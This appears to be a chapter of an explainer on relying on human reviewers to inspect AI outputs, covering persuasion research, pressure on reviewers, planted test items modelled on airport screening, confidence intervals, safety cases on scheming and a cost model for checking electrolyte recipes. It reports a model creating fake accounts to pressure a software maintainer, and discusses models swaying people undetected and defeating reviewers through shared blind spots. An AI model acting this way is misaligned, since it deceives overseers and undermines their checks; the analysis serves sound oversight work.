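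Most of these experiments measured political opinions, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds. A chemist judging a recipe can look things up and has a duty to be right, so she may be harder to persuade. Current models also pose less risk to her than the box games suggest, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. That result covers models older than today's, and Hackenburg and colleagues show how much persuasiveness can change with a new version.

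### Pressure on the reviewer

A manager can wear down reviewers without threatening them, by disputing every flag. About 500 of the example laboratory's 507 daily flags are false alarms, so the manager would be right nearly 99 percent of the time. After some months he would expect to win, and the reviewers would begin to doubt themselves even when they were right. If they withdrew one flag in five, correct and mistaken alike, the laboratory would release 4.4 bad outputs a day, as many as if one in five bad outputs had skipped inspection.

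The launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows what can happen when experts can only advise. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in cold weather. Their managers objected too at first, but overruled the engineers when NASA pushed back, and the shuttle broke apart soon after take-off. A commenter on the forum post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* blames the engineers' lack of a veto and the political pressure on those who decided. A veto would have helped only if the engineers had held it rather than their managers.

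A laboratory therefore needs to protect a reviewer's veto as well as write it into the rules. The recipient's manager should send objections to the specialists who recheck flags, and should not learn who raised the flag. The specialists can then correct the many false alarms without anyone arguing with the reviewer. The laboratory should also not hold false alarms against a reviewer unless they exceed a rate it set in advance. These measures work only if reviewers are independent of the research managers.

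Outsiders may pressure reviewers too, and so may a model. Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to push a software maintainer into accepting its code, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. Maintainers of public software projects do much the same job as reviewers, but their names are public and strangers can write to them. A laboratory can keep its reviewers' names private and let them consider only messages from people whose identity it has confirmed.

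### Whether inspection can hold against a much more capable system

The argument against inspecting a superintelligence is that all these defences depend on human judgement, which a sufficiently capable machine could defeat. In the dialogue that introduces the box games, the speaker who doubts containment says, "Humans are not secure." Defenders of inspection can reply that it only needs to work for weaker systems, or for answers that people can test.

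The persuasion experiments offer limited support for the defenders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 100 times the computing of the largest in their study would shift opinions by 3.19 points on top of 10.6. If that trend continued, a model would need about 25 tenfold increases in computing to shift the average person by 50 points. But the trend is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because changes in training had larger effects than size, and nobody has run the experiment with a machine that understands people far better than they understand themselves.

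A machine may not need to persuade reviewers to get bad outputs past them. If all reviewers miss the same bad outputs, and these make up a share *h* of the total, no number of reviewers can catch more than 1 − *h*. A rough estimate for two breast-screening programmes put *h* at about a fifth. A machine that designs things no human understands could push it close to 1. This is a more serious objection to human review than mind control, because it requires only that the machine be much better at chemistry, for example, than the chemist checking its work.

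Reviewers could respond by refusing whatever they can't explain. This would make a superintelligence mostly useless, since they would refuse its best work, and it would be safe only if they could tell when they had failed to understand something. There is evidence that people often can't. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, programmers who could run their own tests still approved many faulty programs written by a small model. Nobody knows how much worse this gets as the gap in ability between model and reviewer grows.

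The reply that inspection need only work for weaker systems is right but incomplete. Laboratories have such systems now, and catching 70 percent of their bad outputs is better than catching none. But it is hard to tell when a system has become too strong for inspection, because *h* consists of faults that no reviewer notices. Systems will also reach that point at different times in different subjects. A model may write legal memos that any solicitor can correct and also a proof that nobody on the staff can follow. A laboratory should therefore decide subject by subject whether its reviewers can still judge the work.

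Testing answers is a stronger defence because it depends less on the reader. One design removes the machine's incentive to influence people. Some answers go unread, and a program later compares them with what happened. Only these answers count towards the machine's score, and the machine can't predict which they will be, so it scores best by answering as if nobody will read the answer. This works for questions such as next month's price of lithium, where the answer will become known anyway, but not for questions whose outcome depends on people acting on the machine's answer.

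Testing helps more with some kinds of answers than others. A proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid, however clever its source. Testing the electrolyte in ten cells shows whether it works in those cells, but not whether it gives off a toxic gas in a fire. Advice on how to supervise the laboratory's next model is even harder to test, because people might need years to find out whether it was good, and by then they would have acted on it.

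## Testing the inspection and deciding how far to rely on it

A laboratory can't use ordinary records to calculate what share of bad outputs its reviewers catch, because those records don't show which bad outputs they missed. It can measure this rate by planting test items, as airports have long done with baggage screeners.

### Planted threats in real luggage

Screening software at many airports sometimes adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener looks at the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag.

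In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of data from one European airport, where 728 screeners saw 1.2 million planted threat images. The software aimed to plant a threat image in 2.9 percent of bags. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through screening. Screeners caught 79 percent of those items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. Results on planted images are therefore good for comparing screeners, but they overstate the share of real threats that screeners catch.

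Measuring one screener's skill reliably takes many images. With about 100 images per screener, some 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend raising that figure to at least 80 percent before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 80 percent took between 159 and 324 images.

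If the example laboratory planted 100 bad outputs a day among its 10,000, it would need five more reviewers and could measure its staff as a whole within days. But each reviewer would see a planted output only about once a week and would need more than two years to see 100. The laboratory should therefore use planted outputs to judge the whole system and quarterly retests to judge individuals.

Planting bad outputs also raises their share from 0.1 to about 1.1 percent, which should help reviewers catch them, since people miss more of what they rarely see. The measured catch rate therefore holds only while the planting continues.

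### Covert tests at American airports

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officers who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The tests took place at dozens of the country's busiest airports, according to Fortune (2015). If the 70 attempts were a fair sample, the true catch rate was between about 1 and 12 percent. The testers were trying to beat the system, however, so this figure is weak evidence of how often officers find a knife that a passenger forgot to unpack. It is a better guide to what might happen if a model deliberately hid a fault.

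The acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, lost his job. The agency opened a training academy and changed its procedures. After another round of tests at eight airports, the department's inspector general blamed technology and procedures as well as human error (The Washington Times, 2015). A laboratory that retrained its reviewers after every bad result could likewise overlook a fault in its screening software.

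Fortune (2017) reported that a source put the failure rate in new tests "in the ballpark" of 80 percent. A source told ABC News that this was an improvement. It may have been, but both years' rates were leaked, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the two sets of tests were equally hard. The official public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), gives no rates, but it confirms weaknesses in equipment, procedures and officers' performance, and makes eight recommendations.

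The TSA also tests itself, and some of its tests were too easy to recognise. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that checkpoint officers caught more test items when airport staff ran the tests than when headquarters staff ran the same tests. At one airport, the local test coordinator stood at the checkpoint during testing. At another, an officer said colleagues often recognised a test because the staff always used the same bag.

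A separate team of TSA inspectors used better methods. They warned the airport's security director only just before starting, tested several checkpoints at once, and left before word could spread. They also decided in advance which results to exclude, so that nobody could drop an unfavourable one later, and reported a confidence interval with every catch rate. The TSA later concluded that its other test results were not reliable enough for national analysis. According to GAO, the TSA introduced a new programme, Index Testing, in March 2020.

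Finding a weakness did not always lead to a repair. The inspectors had reported nine security weaknesses since 2015 to the office meant to get them fixed, and by September 2018 that office had formally resolved none. In some cases it took up to seven months to decide who was responsible. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a worse case from 2025 and 2026. The department restricted a key finding from new covert tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The rules require a response within 90 days, but the TSA had not formally responded nearly five months after the inspector general's report.

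A laboratory should have people outside the reviewing department test the inspection, and it should name in advance who must act on the results and by when. If nobody acts in time, it should stop releasing the affected kind of output.

### How much a result proves

If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted items, their true catch rate could easily be a little higher or lower than 90 percent. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 percent of repeated tests.

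| Planted items | Caught | 95 percent range for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many items. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in its catch rate from 70 to 60 percent, a laboratory would need about 360 items before the fall and 360 after it.

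The lower the miss rate a laboratory wants to demonstrate, the more planted items it needs. If reviewers miss a share *m* of bad outputs, the chance that they catch all of *n* planted ones is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 1 percent and 300 items, that chance is just under 5 percent. So if reviewers catch all 300, the laboratory can claim with 95 percent confidence that they miss less than 1 percent. If they miss one, the laboratory needs about 470 items to make the same claim. A test with no misses needs about 3/*m* items for this level of confidence, or 3,000 for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

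These estimates assume that planted faults resemble real ones, but test designers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Suppose those kinds make up 80 percent of real faults, and reviewers catch 90 percent of them and 30 percent of the rest. The true catch rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent, but the test will show about 90. Planting 10,000 items would narrow the range to between 89.4 and 90.6 percent, which still excludes the true rate.

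A list of the faults that recipients find after release gives some idea of how well the planted items cover real faults. If 8 of the last 20 were of kinds that no planted item covered, the planted set is too narrow. To widen it, the laboratory can ask outsiders to design some items and have the model write faulty versions of its own recipes.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted items. At the European airport, screeners' catch rate on projected images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better skill and how much from familiarity with the images. Each type of X-ray machine had about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10 percent of them a year. In an earlier study at another airport, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic.

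Reviewers might recognize a planted electrolyte recipe because no real chemist would have made the request, or because somebody edited the fault in by hand. To check, the laboratory could give people who know the work 50 planted outputs and 50 real faulty outputs from the log, and ask them which are planted. If they do clearly better than guessing, the laboratory needs new planted outputs.

Immediate feedback is also risky, because a screener who learns that the software planted nothing may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Specialists should therefore examine a flagged output before reviewers learn whether it was planted. The store must also block the release of a planted output, even if every reviewer approves it.

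### Warning signs in the log

Routine records can show that something is wrong before the next test result. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| What the log shows | Possible harmless cause | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer approves 2,000-word outputs in two minutes | They are near-copies of outputs she has already read | A colleague rereads them, and a manager checks her workload |
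| Flags fall from 507 to 400 a day while outputs rise from 10,000 to 15,000 | The model has improved | Extra planted items, and a cap on intake if reviewers miss more of them |
| Two reviewers agree on all of 200 outputs | The outputs were unusually clear-cut | New pairings, and a check that neither can see the other's verdict |
| Reviewers catch every planted item for months | They are very good at the job | Harder planted items |

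At 250 words a minute, reading a 2,000-word recipe once takes eight minutes, without checking any quantities. A two-minute approval therefore means the reviewer did not read most of it. A long approval time proves less, because she may have left the page open during lunch. If managers set a minimum reading time, more reviewers would leave the page open without reading it.

At the old flagging rate, 15,000 outputs would produce about 760 flags, so 400 is a large drop. Planted items can help explain it. If reviewers still catch as many planted items as before, the model has probably improved. If they catch fewer, they are probably overloaded or more reluctant to raise a flag.

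A manager has more reason to worry about reviewers who never disagree than about reviewers who often do. If two reviewers each flag 5 percent of harmless outputs independently, they will disagree on 9.5 percent of them, or 19 in 200. Reviewers with the same training will raise some of the same false alarms, so they will disagree less often than that. But if they never disagree in 200 outputs, one is probably copying the other, or both have stopped flagging anything.

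### What a written case has to specify

Anyone who decides to rely on inspection should be able to write down why. Safety engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In April 2026 a team of six outsiders published a critical review of it, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues).

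Google DeepMind based part of its argument on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. Barrett and colleagues objected that the safety case never described this oversight, including who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly they can intervene, and where they send a problem they cannot resolve.

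They also doubted that ordinary oversight is strong enough for the argument to hold. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, although nobody was hiding anything. A model can also produce more than people can review, and all its copies may make the same mistake. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being detected.

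Knight Capital's loss shows that oversight can fail, but one accident doesn't show how often it fails. Google DeepMind had itself acknowledged several of these weaknesses, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. The objection about missing detail is the strongest, because nobody can assess oversight that has not been described. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) similarly warn that human approval in general can be a "veneer" over an automated process. They want a substantive argument that the person can understand the system and detect its failures.

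A written case for inspecting electrolyte recipes would have to identify the model version, the recipients and what they may do with a recipe. It would describe who reads each recipe, what they must know, how long they have, who can release it and who can overrule a refusal. It would give the catch rate and false-alarm rate with their ranges, and identify who designed the planted items. It would also estimate how many bad recipes will get through in a year and name the person who accepts that number. If the model helped write the screening software or the log, the case should disclose this, because a fault in the model could then weaken the inspection too.

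The case also needs conditions under which it lapses, such as a new model, more outputs than the staff can read, or a catch rate on planted items below 60 percent. Barrett and colleagues note that for systems capable of severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Planted items could never show that reviewers miss so few faults, because that would take three billion items without a miss, or about 82,000 years at 100 a day. If a single miss could cause severe harm, the case has to include safeguards other than inspection.

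Checking a new model takes time, and companies usually want to use it at once. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow.

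Anthropic says the wait is meant to slow AI's improvement of itself, but it also leaves time for checks. In 14 days, the example laboratory could plant 1,400 faulty outputs by the new model and measure its reviewers' catch rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, or some 20 days for six people working full-time, so a similar review would not fit in the 14 days. Staff can still use the model for other work during the wait.

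Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls it "non-negligible". His group's model predicts that keeping the wait in place throughout AI's rapid improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for legislation would delay it by about two months. Both forecasts are very uncertain.

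### A worked decision for electrolyte recipes

Suppose the laboratory must decide whether to inspect its electrolyte recipes, each worth $2,000 to it. These figures are invented. A reading costs $100, the delay costs the recipient $50, and a false alarm costs $400 in specialists' time and further waiting. One reader catches 70 percent of bad recipes and flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If either of two readers can stop a recipe, and they work independently but share a blind spot, they catch 79 percent of bad recipes and flag 9.75 percent of harmless ones. They read at the same time, so the second adds no delay.

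With inspection, the average cost per recipe is

*R* + *D* + *f*(1 − *b*)*A* + *b*(1 − *c*)*M*,

where *R* is the cost of reading, *D* the cost of delay, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. As before, *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Without inspection, the cost is *bM*.

| Fault | No inspection | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
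| 1 recipe in 100, costing $10,000 | $100 | $200 | $310 |
| 1 recipe in 100, costing $50,000 | $500 | $320 | $394 |
| 1 recipe in 10,000, costing $100 million | $10,000 | $3,170 | $2,389 |

If a bad recipe ruins a $10,000 batch, inspection costs more than it saves. If the batch is worth $50,000, one reader is the best choice, and would still be worth having with a catch rate of only 35 percent. The base rate of bad recipes matters more here. If fewer than about 1 recipe in 200 were bad, the laboratory would do better to release them all unread. It can estimate how many were bad by dividing the number of confirmed faults by the catch rate. At a catch rate of 70 percent, 7 confirmed faults in 1,000 recipes suggest that about 10 were bad.

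The third row is for a fault that could cause a fatal fire at a factory. Two readers are now better than one, but the average cost is still more than the recipe is worth, so the laboratory should not use the recipes with inspection as the only safeguard. More readers would not change this, because nobody on the staff can detect 20 percent of the faults, and those faults alone keep the expected loss at $2,000 or more, before counting the readers' pay.

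With two readers and 1,000 recipes a year, the chance of at least one such fire within ten years would be 19 percent. A company that could not survive such a fire might refuse that risk even if the average cost looked acceptable.

The laboratory could instead limit the damage by requiring people to test every recipe in a sealed chamber first. If that cut the cost of a miss from $100 million to $5 million, the costs would match the second row, and one reader would again be the best choice. The chamber would also help if dangerous recipes were more common than 1 in 10,000. The laboratory can't easily check that figure, because at 1,000 recipes a year it would expect to produce only one dangerous recipe in ten years.
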